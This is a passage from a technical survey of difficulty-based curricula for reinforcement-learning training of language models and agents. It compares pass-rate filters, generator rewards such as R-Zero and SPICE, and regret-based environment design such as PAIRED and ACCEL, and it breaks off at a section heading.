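| Algorithm and training set | Final test accuracy without LILO | With LILO | Reduction in steps |
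|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The last column compares how many steps each run took to reach the ordinary run's best accuracy. LILO improved the final result in all five cases, by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. The solvers trained on MATH also gained 1.0 and 1.9 points on CollegeMath and 0.3 and 0.4 on OlympiadBench, two benchmarks from other sources. Only the VinePPO run on GSM8K needed a doubled pool, eight times the batch size.

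Counting training steps overstates LILO's savings, because LILO samples four times as many attempts per step. In the PPO runs, sampling time rose from 20 to 80 seconds per step while the update stayed at 200 seconds, so each step took 27% longer. LILO needed 2.5 times fewer steps on MATH, so it still took only about half the time, but it sampled 1.6 times as many attempts. In the GRPO run, it sampled about 2.7 times as many.

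The time LILO saves therefore depends on how long sampling takes relative to the update. If sampling initially took as long as the update, a pool four times as large would make each step 2.5 times as long and exactly cancel the saving on MATH. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) objects to LILO and similar methods because of this overhead. The overhead matters much less for VinePPO, which already samples so much that LILO added only 50 seconds to a step of 2,000 seconds.

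Foster and colleagues also describe a version with no extra sampling. It makes two attempts at every candidate problem, then uses the remaining attempts in pairs on problems that look learnable. The resulting batches were nearly as learnable as those from the full method. One weakness is that the first two attempts at a problem with a pass rate of one half have the same result half the time. The method then estimates the problem's learnability as zero and makes no more attempts at it.

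LILO didn't make the solvers generalise better from their training problems. On GSM8K, training accuracy neared 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%. LILO raised training accuracy faster, but the ratio between training and test accuracy was the same as without it. LILO barely improved Oat-Zero-1.5B, which was already heavily trained. Foster and colleagues suggest that this model may have lacked capacity, overfitted, or forgotten old problems as it learned new ones.

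### Where to put the band

Bae and colleagues tested two types of band at every step. Balanced bands remove problems from both ends of the difficulty range, while skewed bands remove them from only one end.

| Problems kept | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3% |
| 0 < s < 1 | 28.1% |
| 0.1 < s < 0.9 | 28.4% |
| 0.2 < s < 0.8 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 < s < 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 < s < 0.6 | 29.9% |
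| s > 0 | 24.9% |
| s > 0.2 | 25.9% |
| s > 0.4 | 23.8% |
| s < 1 | 24.2% |
| s < 0.8 | 24.8% |
| s < 0.6 | 25.8% |

(For 0 < s < 1, the paper gives an average of 27.3%, but the five scores it lists average 28.1%.)

All five balanced bands beat plain GRPO, and all six skewed bands did worse than plain GRPO. Learnability alone doesn't explain the skewed results. Groups in which every attempt failed give the solver no training signal about correctness, so replacing them by keeping only problems with s > 0 should have helped or made no difference. Instead, the average fell by 1.4 points.

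One possible reason is that the solver was also rewarded for formatting its answers and sticking to one language, so it could still learn from a group of wrong answers. The result may also be due to chance, since one of the five benchmarks, AIME, has only 30 problems, and a single extra correct answer on it raises the overall average by 0.67 points. The results for the three narrowest balanced bands are too close to rank.

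With a 7-billion-parameter solver, plain GRPO reached 39.6%, keeping only mixed groups reached 39.9%, and keeping only pass rates from 0.3 to 0.7 reached 41.8%. With the smaller model, the run restricted to pass rates from 0.4 to 0.6 exceeded plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half the updates, but it needed so many extra attempts to fill its batches that it took longer overall.

In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested pass-rate bands on open-ended questions, where a judging model checks each answer against a list of criteria. They filtered the questions once before training a 32-billion-parameter model, keeping those with starting pass rates between 20% and 50%. They concluded that having a filter matters considerably more than its exact limits.

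Their results on the difficult prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark of response quality, support this. Training with the filter raised the score from 71.0 to 76.5, while training without it lowered the score to 69.7. In a separate comparison of three bands, the default band raised the score by 2.6 points, a 40–60% band by 1.7 and a 10–30% band by 1.3. The comparisons used different judges, so the scores aren't on the same scale, but each gain can be compared with the default band's gain from the same experiment.

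The same calculation gives the opposite result on ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts, where training without a filter kept 62% of the default band's gain and the 10–30% band kept only 14%. The 10–30% band left 3,500 training examples, compared with 8,000 for the default, so the smaller dataset may explain its poor result.

### The case for the hardest problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, got better results from training on hard problems than on problems of medium difficulty. They measured each problem's difficulty once, using five attempts per problem on GSM8K and ten on a task about tracking shuffled objects. They then trained separate copies of a model on the hardest tenth of the problems, the easiest tenth, a tenth from around the median, and a random tenth. Every run used the same number of problems, attempts and updates.

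| Gain on GSM8K, percentage points | Easiest | Median | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |

The hardest tenth also gave the best results for all three models on the object-tracking task. These results conflict with a fixed rule of keeping only problems with starting pass rates of 20% to 80%. In a related test on GSM8K, more than a third of the problems had starting pass rates below 25%, so the hardest tenth must have been well below that cutoff. A one-time filter might have removed most of the hardest tenth.

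The results fit a frontier that moves during training better than a fixed one. The labels "hard" and "median" reflect the solver's performance before training, and these solvers improved by 30 points or more. Pikus and colleagues recorded how often a group of attempts during training included both successes and failures. On GSM8K this happened in 30% to 40% of the updates for the hardest tenth of problems, 19% to 25% for the median tenth and 4% to 8% for the easiest. Across models and selections, this share accounted for about two thirds of the variation in improvement. Apparently the solver soon always solved the problems that were middling at the start, while some of the hardest became solvable. This may also be why Bae and colleagues' one-time filter gave no improvement when it used the solver's starting pass rates.

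The paper's practical advice is weaker than its title suggests. The experiment is meant for developers who can afford to annotate only a tenth of their problems, but measuring a problem's pass rate already requires its correct answer. On GSM8K, the measurement also took about 37,000 attempts, compared with 8,000 for the training. The paper claims that hard problems generalise better to difficult competition maths, but its evidence is 15 AIME problems, of which the model trained on the hardest tenth solved one more than the untrained model.

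### Comparisons at an equal number of attempts

Bae and colleagues and Foster and colleagues gave their filtered solvers extra attempts to choose from, but Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) held the number of attempts fixed in *DataFlex-RL*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 maths, logic and science problems, with five attempts per problem, and ran each of 13 methods with 12 random seeds. Ordinary GRPO raised the average over 12 benchmarks from 42.0% to 49.8%. A filter that kept only pass rates strictly between 20% and 80% added 0.08 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.67 to 0.82. None of the other seven ways of selecting or reweighting attempts showed a clear benefit either.

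This filter removed groups from the update after the solver had written them, without replacing them. Groups with five identical results contribute almost nothing, but the filter also removed groups with one or four successes, which carry some signal. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect an improvement. The result suggests that the benefit in the earlier experiments came mostly from refilling the batch, so that each update contained more useful groups.

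Foster and colleagues argue that extra attempts wouldn't have let their ordinary runs catch up, because many of those runs levelled off at a lower accuracy. That is a reasonable argument against training for longer, but they didn't report the accuracy of an unfiltered solver trained on the entire fourfold pool at each step. They rejected that option because updating on all those attempts takes much more time than sampling them.

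Liang and colleagues also tried the filter on other models. With three seeds each, it lowered the average by about 0.8 points for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and raised it by 1.2 for one with 14 billion. These differences may disappear with more seeds, as one selection method led the Qwen2.5-7B comparison after three seeds but fell below ordinary GRPO after all twelve. Liang and colleagues caution that their results don't rule out gains from longer training or other settings.

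Two smaller studies also give mixed evidence. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) registered his hypotheses before training a 4-billion-parameter model on a counting task. Restricting the training set to problems the starting model sometimes solved didn't help rejection sampling. An earlier study of the same task had found that GRPO learned up to five times as efficiently from problems of mixed difficulty as from easy ones, but Chaudhry's evidence on this was inconclusive. *CircuitLens* (2026) selects problems using signals from inside the model instead of pass rates. It beat random selection by up to 2.9% on a varied collection of problems and had no detectable effect on a narrow one.

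### Forgetting easy problems

A filter that removes mastered problems also stops the solver from practising them, so it may forget how to solve them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They first trained it on data in which some digits were common and others rare, then used GRPO on data dominated by the rare ones. The share of test images the network could recognise within a given number of attempts rose at first, then fell as it got steadily worse at the common digits. They report that prolonged training on hard problems also makes language models forget easy ones.

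Training on a problem of middling difficulty can have the same effect. *ReSI-Math* (2026) repeatedly trained a model on a single problem that the model had solved in 11 of 16 attempts. Afterwards the model solved that problem every time, but its success on a family of problems it had mastered fell from 64 out of 64 attempts to 23. Training on one problem at a time is an extreme case, and a normal batch is more varied.

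Solvers also forget when training uses no difficulty filter. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) measured a model's accuracy on 700 problems, with 64 attempts at each, before and after ordinary GRPO. Accuracy fell on 13% of the problems, although some of those drops must be sampling noise. *RLoop* (2025) finds that as ordinary training continues, solvers start to forget how to solve old problems about as fast as they learn to solve new ones, which explains why their overall scores stop rising.

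Comparing filtered and unfiltered solvers on easy problems would show whether a filter makes this worse, and Bae and colleagues' results allow a small comparison. On the easiest level of MATH500, a 500-problem benchmark, the solver trained with plain GRPO scored 88.4% and the one trained with a filter band from 0.3 to 0.7 scored 83.7%. The difference is two problems out of 43, and the filtered solver did better on all four harder levels.

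The risk probably depends on the filter's design. A filter that keeps measuring the whole collection can return a forgotten problem to training once the solver starts getting it wrong, while one that permanently removes solved problems can't. Rutherford and colleagues' method for simulated robots offers another safeguard by mixing highly learnable tasks with randomly chosen ones throughout training.

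## Rewarding a generator for problems of the right difficulty

A difficulty reward trains a generator to write new problems of the right difficulty for the current solver, whereas a filter can only pick from existing ones. In each round, the generator writes a batch of problems, the solver makes G attempts at each, and both models learn from the results. The generator's reward for a problem depends on the solver's measured pass rate, s.

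The generator's update uses advantages, just as the solver's does. Suppose the generator writes four problems, which the solver gets right in 1, 4, 8 and 0 of eight attempts. The reward is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed, except that a problem solved always or never earns nothing. The rewards are then 0.875, 0.5, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.34. The first problem has an advantage of +0.53 and the second +0.16, while the other two have −0.34 each. The update makes problems like the first more probable, but the reward contains no information about what made that problem hard.

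### Absolute Zero: programs that Python can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used the reward in this example. A single model plays both roles under different prompts. It starts with no training problems apart from one trivial program that returns its own input. Every task combines a program, an input and the output that the program produces, and the solver has to supply whichever part is missing:

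- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that produces that output. Any input that works counts as correct.
- In induction, it sees a short description and half of a set of input–output pairs, and writes a program that must also handle the other half.

For deduction and abduction, the generator writes only the program and the input, and Python computes the output, so the answer key doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. Python also rejects programs that crash, use restricted packages or give different outputs on two runs. To encourage variety, the prompt includes some of the generator's past tasks and an instruction to write a different one.

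Absolute Zero raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on programming and maths benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparison model trained on human-curated problems reached 48.6%, after training on 57,000 maths problems. However, that model started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, from which Absolute Zero reached only 46.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, Absolute Zero gained 3.2 points, while training on curated maths problems gained 4.5. Self-made tasks were thus roughly as useful as curated ones. That is still impressive, because the Coder model's maths average rose by 15.2 points although Absolute Zero trained it only on programs.

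Little of this improvement came from the difficulty reward. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the current model for new tasks, the plain Qwen2.5-7B improved from 39.8% to 45.4%, four fifths of the full gain. Training the generator as well added 1.4 points. Removing the past tasks from the generator's prompt lowered the score by 3.0 points, and training on deduction alone lowered it by 3.5. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the two roles interfere with each other when one model learns both.

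### R-Zero: a reward that peaks at one half

Python can't work out the answer to a maths question written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore do without an answer key. The solver makes ten attempts at each question, and its most common answer stands in for the correct one. If a share v of the attempts give that answer, the generator earns

1 − 2|v − ½|,

which is largest when exactly half of the attempts agree.

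The share v can differ from the pass rate because the solver's most common answer may be wrong. If the solver gives the correct answer in three of ten attempts and the same wrong answer in the other seven, the wrong answer becomes the key, and the generator earns the same reward as if the solver had been right seven times. If all ten attempts give different answers, v is 0.1 and the generator still earns 0.2, whereas it earns nothing when all ten agree.

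A generator trained only on this reward could write the same good question over and over. R-Zero therefore groups similarly worded questions in each batch and subtracts each group's share of the batch from its members' rewards.

The generator and the solver start as copies of one model and take turns training. The generator gets five updates while the solver stays frozen. It then writes 8,000 questions, and a filter keeps those for which three to seven of the solver's ten attempts give the most common answer. The solver gets 15 updates on these questions, with a reward for matching that answer, and the cycle starts again. When a single model did both jobs, its average maths score peaked at 47.3% after the first cycle, compared with 49.1% after the third cycle for separate models.

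The table shows averages on seven maths benchmarks. In the middle column, the solver trained on questions from a generator that had received no updates.

| Starting model | Before training | Untrained generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6% | 45.0% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6% | 52.1% | 53.7% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6% | 27.5% | 29.3% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

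Training the generator added 4.9 points for Qwen3-4B and between 1.5 and 1.8 for the other models. On three general reasoning benchmarks, Qwen3-4B rose from 26.3% to 31.2%. The abstract of *R-Zero* gives a general-reasoning gain of 7.54 points, but the project page shows that this figure comes from an average that includes maths.

The same 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.6% on maths after training on human-labelled problems, slightly more than with R-Zero. Using R-Zero first and then labelled problems beat labelled problems alone by 2.35 points, so the generated questions can help even when good human ones are available. But the model's scores fell sharply in the fourth cycle, so the loop can't run indefinitely.

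R-Zero's results depend on its filter and repetition penalty as well as the generator's difficulty reward. Removing the filter lowered the maths average by 1.7 points and the general average by 4.5. Removing the repetition penalty lowered them by 3.3 and 2.4 points.

Huang and colleagues justify the target pass rate of one half with the lower bound from Bae and colleagues, but that bound fails at one half. R-Zero trained its solver with a penalty of only 0.01 for moving away from the starting solver. At that value, the exact formula behind the bound favours problems that the solver gets right one time in a hundred. The size of the solver's update is a better reason to target one half.

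Among later systems, *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses the reward unchanged, and *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a bonus for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) trains models to use tools when answering questions about images. It criticizes the reward for measuring only how confused the solver is, since a confusing question may not need a tool.

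### Other rewards for difficulty

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, give the generator a document that the solver can't see. The generator writes a question and takes the answer from the document, and the solver makes eight attempts. The reward depends on the variance of their scores, s(1 − s):

exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)²/0.02).

This curve is broad near its peak. A question that the solver answers correctly in two of eight attempts still receives a reward of 0.82, but one that it answers correctly only once receives 0.37.

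Two other systems use versions of 1 − s. *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains models that answer questions by searching for information. When k of G attempts are correct, its generator earns (G − k)/(G − 1), which is 1 − s rescaled so that a single correct attempt earns 1. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a generator that plants bugs in software a reward of 1 − (1 + α)s, with α set to 0.8. Bugs that the solver always or never fixes earn −α.

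Open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or writing a story, have no right answer from which to compute a pass rate. In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a judging model instead gives each response a mark between 0 and 1. The generator's reward is 1 minus the average mark, less a repetition penalty. On its own, this reward would favour the tasks that the solver handles worst, including hopeless ones. J-Zero therefore finds the frontier in a separate step. The solver responds several times to each task in a larger pool and trains on the tasks whose marks have the largest standard deviation. If every mark were 0 or 1, the standard deviation would be √(s(1 − s)), which ranks tasks in the same order as learnability.

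The table compares the rewards for eight attempts, leaving out repetition and format penalties. For R-Zero, s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, so s can't be zero. The learnability row is multiplied by four so that it peaks at 1, and the J-Zero row assumes that every mark is 0 or 1.

| Reward | s = 0 | s = 1/8 | s = 1/4 | s = 1/2 | s = 3/4 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
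| 1 − s, zero at both ends (Absolute Zero) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 − 1.8s, −0.8 at both ends (Wei and colleagues) | −0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.35 | −0.80 |
| Straight-sided peak at one half (R-Zero) | – | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Learnability, 4s(1 − s) | 0 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Broad peak at one half (SPICE) | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 1 − average mark (J-Zero) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

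J-Zero raised Qwen3-4B's average on benchmarks with checkable answers from 44.9% to 54.4%, while R-Zero raised it to 49.6%. On three open-ended benchmarks, J-Zero raised the average from 9.6 to 20.8, and R-Zero raised it to 12.7. We can learn little about the difficulty reward from these results, because J-Zero also starts with a ready-made judging model twice the size of the solver and keeps training it. Chu and colleagues found that with a frozen judge, the two averages still reached 52.7% and 16.4, so much of the advantage over R-Zero did not depend on training the judge.

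### The pass rate a generator will aim for

The reward 1 − s is highest for the smallest measured pass rate above zero, but the generator can't reliably get it by making problems almost impossible. It can at best control the true pass rate p, and s then varies by chance. If p is tiny, all G attempts will usually fail and the problem will get no reward.

Wei and colleagues analyse this trade-off by averaging the reward over all possible results of the G attempts. For their reward, the calculation has three parts:

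1. The measured pass rate s averages p, so the line 1 − (1 + α)s averages 1 − (1 + α)p.
2. At s = 1 the line already gives −α, so the special rule for problems that the solver always solves changes nothing.
3. At s = 0 the line gives 1 but the generator receives −α. This costs it 1 + α, and it happens with probability (1 − p)^G.

The expected reward is therefore

1 − (1 + α)p − (1 + α)(1 − p)^G.

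Setting its slope to zero gives G(1 − p)^(G−1) = 1, so the best target is

p* = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1)).

The target pass rate doesn't depend on α. Multiplying Absolute Zero's reward by 1 + α and subtracting α gives the reward that Wei and colleagues use, so the two have the same target, as does π-Play's. α matters only relative to other penalties, such as the −1 for a bug that fails the validity checks. Wei and colleagues put the target at around 0.2 for eight attempts, a little below the formula's 0.26. The difference matters little, because a true pass rate of 0.2 gives 97% of the maximum expected reward under Absolute Zero's version.

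| Attempts G | Best target p* | Average number correct | Chance that all fail | Learnability at p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 1.5 | 16% | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 2.1 | 9% | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.17 | 2.7 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 4.1 | 1% | 0.06 |

More attempts per problem push the generator towards harder problems, because the reward discourages hard problems only through the risk that every attempt fails. At a true pass rate of 0.1, eight attempts all fail 43% of the time, but 64 attempts all fail only about 0.1% of the time. A developer who runs more attempts to measure difficulty more accurately therefore also changes the difficulty that the reward favours. With 64 attempts, the pass rate that earns the highest reward has only a quarter of the maximum learnability.

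Rewards that treat s and 1 − s alike avoid this side effect. The expected value of s(1 − s) is (1 − 1/G)p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 for any G above 1. To target a different pass rate, Wei and colleagues consider the more general reward s^a(1 − s)^b, which peaks at a pass rate close to a/(a + b) when G is large. With a = 1 and b = 3, the target would be about 0.25 and would stay there as G increased.

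These calculations assume that the generator can hit its target exactly. With the reward 1 − s and eight attempts, missing p* by 0.15 lowers the expected reward more than twice as much when the problem is too hard as when it is too easy. A generator with poor control over difficulty therefore does better if its problems are somewhat easier than p* on average.

### How noise blurs the rewards

When a generator learns from only a few attempts at each problem, the rewards it receives differ less than their formulas suggest. The next table gives the expected reward under each formula with eight attempts, as a percentage of that formula's highest expected reward. The R-Zero column assumes that the solver only ever gives two different answers.

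| True pass rate p | 1 − s | Peak at one half (R-Zero) | s(1 − s) | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44% | 14% | 19% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 27% | 36% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

The last two columns are almost identical, so SPICE's more complicated formula gives the generator nearly the same incentive as plain learnability. R-Zero's reward has a straight-sided peak that is only a little narrower. The 1 − s reward differs more because it favours harder problems, but it is still at three quarters of its maximum at a pass rate of one half.

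Liu and colleagues tested four rewards in SPICE with Qwen3-4B. One was a simple threshold that gave 1 when some attempts were correct and others wrong, and 0 otherwise.

| Generator's reward | Seven maths benchmarks | Four general benchmarks | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − s | 48.2% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| Threshold | 48.6% | 31.6% | 42.4% |
| Peak at one half (R-Zero) | 50.0% | 33.9% | 44.1% |
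| SPICE | 50.6% | 35.0% | 44.9% |

(The last column is the average implied by the other two. The paper prints lower overall figures for the first three rewards, which makes SPICE's lead look larger.)

The two rewards with a clear peak at one half did best. The threshold reward also favours one half, but it is nearly flat from 0.25 to 0.75, so it gives the generator little guidance within that range. The 0.8-point gap between SPICE's reward and R-Zero's is weak evidence that either is better, because it comes from one score per reward on a single model. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, one method's early lead disappeared when they ran more random seeds.

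Wei and colleagues removed the difficulty reward altogether, so their generator earned 1 for any bug that passed the validity checks and −1 for any other. The solver improved almost as much as before. They suggest that a single noisy number is too little for the generator to learn what makes a bug hard, and that problems of the wrong difficulty waste computation without harming the solver. The generator still kept changing, because it shared its parameters with the improving solver.

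This agrees with the small gain from training the generator in Absolute Zero. The strongest evidence against this is the 4.9-point difference between trained and untrained generators for Qwen3-4B in R-Zero, but that comparison changes more than the difficulty of the questions, because the trained generator also learns from the repetition penalty and the format check.

### Whether the problems get harder

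A constant pass rate during training can't show whether the generator is making harder problems, because the solver is improving at the same time. A better test is to freeze one solver and give it questions from successive versions of the generator.

Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of R-Zero's first three cycles and used answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the reference. The solver from the first cycle scored 59% on the first set, 53% on the second and 47% on the third. The original model, before any training, scored 48%, 52.5% and 44%. With 200 questions per set, the standard error of a difference between two sets is about 5 points, so the solver's 12-point fall is probably real. The original model's scores show no clear trend. The generator may not account for all of the solver's fall, because the questions had also passed through R-Zero's filter, which selects harder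 questions as the solver improves.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with SPICE on 128 documents. They froze the solver after 200 updates and gave it questions from generators trained for 200 to 640 updates. The solver's pass rate fell from 55% to 35% as the generator trained longer. When they froze the generator instead, the pass rate rose from 55% to 85% with later solvers. Training had therefore made the generator's questions harder and the solver better at answering them, as intended.

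In one example from SPICE, an early generator used a passage about the scale of the solar system to write a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. A later generator used the same passage to write a problem about an alien planet with perfect solar eclipses. The problem gave the size and distance of the planet's moon, made the planet's star as large as the Sun, and required the solver to find the distance to the star. The solver has to infer that the moon and the star must look equally large in the sky, then calculate the distance from the ratio of their sizes.

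A frozen solver's score would also fall if later questions were more ambiguous or their reference answers were wrong more often. R-Zero's majority-vote answers did become less accurate over the same three cycles. Huang and colleagues' test uses GPT-4o's answers instead, but counts them all as correct, even on the hardest questions.

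## Searching for problems with high regret

Most difficulty rewards give the generator zero or a negative reward when the solver fails every attempt. Without that rule, the generator gets the highest reward for problems that nobody can solve. Researchers who trained agents in simulated mazes had already encountered this flaw by 2020. They fixed it by rewarding the generator for regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a problem and the solver's score. An impossible problem has zero regret because the solver's score is already the best achievable.

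### What a pure adversary builds

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a solver to find a goal in mazes that a generator built block by block. The solver could see only a small area in front of it. When the generator's reward was the negative of the solver's score, the generator had an incentive to wall off the goal.

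In a second test, the generator pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. A cap on its pushes rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the generator drove the robot's reward to zero and held it there for the rest of the run.

The objective itself is faulty, so better training wouldn't fix this. If even one possible problem is unsolvable, every solver has the same worst-case score of zero. Maximizing the worst-case score then gives no reason to prefer a good solver to a useless one.

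### PAIRED: estimating regret with a second agent

To calculate regret, the developer has to know the best achievable score, and usually nobody does. PAIRED, the system that Dennis and colleagues built, estimates it with a second agent, called the antagonist. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator places the starting point, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time.
2. The solver and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
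3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the solver's average score.
4. The generator and the antagonist train to increase this number, and the solver trains to reduce it.

A maze with a walled-off goal now gives the generator no reward, since both agents fail. If faster solutions score higher, the generator gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the solver can't yet solve. Suppose the antagonist scores 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one, while the solver scores 0 in both. The generator's reward is then 0.9 for the short maze and 0.6 for the long one. Once the solver has learned the short maze, the generator has to find a harder one to keep getting a high reward. Without the bonus for speed, the reward would be 1 for both mazes, so the generator wouldn't be rewarded more for starting with the easier one.

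Dennis and colleagues tested the trained solvers on mazes that people had designed. In a maze called Labyrinth, the PAIRED solver succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for a solver trained against the pure adversary and 0% for one trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, the PAIRED solver succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two never succeeded.

### The guarantee, and why PAIRED often falls short of it

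In theory, PAIRED also guarantees the solver the smallest possible worst-case regret if training meets two conditions. Training must reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can do better by changing its behaviour alone, and the generator and antagonist together must be doing as well as they can against the solver. The proof treats the generator and antagonist as a single player whose gains are the solver's losses, so the standard theorem for two-player zero-sum games applies.

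This minimax-regret property is useful when success scores clearly higher than failure. If some solver could succeed on every solvable problem, its regret would always be small, coming only from minor differences such as a few wasted steps. If a solver failed on even one solvable problem, its worst-case regret would be at least as large as the gap between success and failure. Minimising worst-case regret therefore selects a solver that succeeds on every solvable problem.

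Training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and in practice PAIRED can fail badly. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a run on simulated racetracks in which the generator found tracks that suited the antagonist but not the solver. The solver fell behind, so the generator could earn regret from simpler and simpler tracks. After five million steps, the solver still couldn't drive around simple round tracks that the antagonist found easy, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks.

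The generator's task is also hard. In the maze experiments, it has to set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward, and it often settles on a narrow set of designs. Mediratta and colleagues rewarded the models for varying their choices and, in some versions, had the solver imitate the antagonist. With changes like these, PAIRED matched or beat the best methods that didn't train a generator.

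### Replaying and mutating random levels

Those competing methods generate many random problems, called levels, and keep the most promising ones. A level might be one particular maze. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) introduced the approach in *Prioritized Level Replay*. Their solver had a second output that predicted its future reward, and they scored each level by the average size of the prediction errors. They expected large errors on levels at the limit of the solver's ability, where results vary, and small errors on levels it always failed. The method usually replays levels with high scores, but it also favours levels the solver hasn't tried for a long time, because their scores are out of date.

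Large prediction errors don't necessarily indicate regret, so Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) replaced them with estimates of regret in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. They also stopped training the solver on new random levels and used its attempts at them only to decide which levels to keep. This discards half the training data in a typical run but gives the method the same guarantee as PAIRED.

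Their theorem shows that if some of the training still uses random levels, the solver's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to twice the range of possible scores, multiplied by the share of random training. If that share is one half, the allowance covers the whole range and the theorem guarantees nothing. On copies of 20 Formula One tracks, the solver that didn't train on random levels did better than the original version with half as many updates. In the mazes, both versions needed fewer than 250 million steps to overtake a version of PAIRED trained for three billion.

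Random search becomes less effective as the number of possible levels grows, because few random levels are at the frontier. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, addressed this with ACCEL, which mutates levels that have already proved useful:

1. Start with very simple levels, such as empty rooms, and keep those with high estimated regret.
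2. Train the solver on a level from this store.
3. Make a few random edits to the level, such as adding or removing a wall.
4. Let the solver attempt the edited level without training on it, and store it if its estimated regret is high.

This works if small edits usually change regret only slightly, so that edited versions of a useful level are often useful too. Over many rounds, the edits turn empty rooms into complicated mazes. On mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than any in training, ACCEL's solver succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for prioritised level replay, and all the other methods failed. On rough terrain, a simulated two-legged robot trained with ACCEL scored almost three times as high as one trained with prioritised level replay.

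### Two estimates of regret

Replay and ACCEL don't use an antagonist and usually estimate regret in one of two ways, both based on the solver's predictions. Let V(t) be the reward the solver expects from step t onwards in an attempt of about T steps, and let r(t) be the reward it receives at step t. The prediction error is δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t), where γ discounts later rewards. The advantage A(t) is the sum of the errors from step t onwards, with the error k steps later multiplied by (γλ)^k, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1.

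Positive value loss averages the advantages over the attempt, counting negative ones as zero:

PVL = (1/T) × Σ max(A(t), 0).

Maximum Monte Carlo compares each prediction with R_max, the highest total reward that the solver has ever received on that level:

MaxMC = (1/T) × Σ (R_max − V(t)).

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that positive value loss is highly biased because it depends on the current solver's behavior. Maximum Monte Carlo reduces this bias by using the best past result, but it still relies on value predictions.

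A simple case shows how much accurate predictions matter. Suppose an attempt ends with a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, γ and λ are both 1, and the solver's prediction stays constant throughout. If the solver correctly predicts its pass rate p, a success exceeds the prediction by 1 − p and happens with probability p, so positive value loss averages p(1 − p), which is learnability. Maximum Monte Carlo gives 1 − p, which is the true regret if a perfect solver would always succeed. Now suppose the solver can't tell levels apart and predicts 0.7 for all of them.

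| Pass rate p | PVL, correct predictions | MaxMC, correct predictions | PVL, always predicting 0.7 | MaxMC, always predicting 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

With the poor predictions, positive value loss rises in proportion to the pass rate and is highest for levels the solver has mastered. Maximum Monte Carlo indicates only whether the solver has ever succeeded on a level.

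### "No Regrets": the estimates tested

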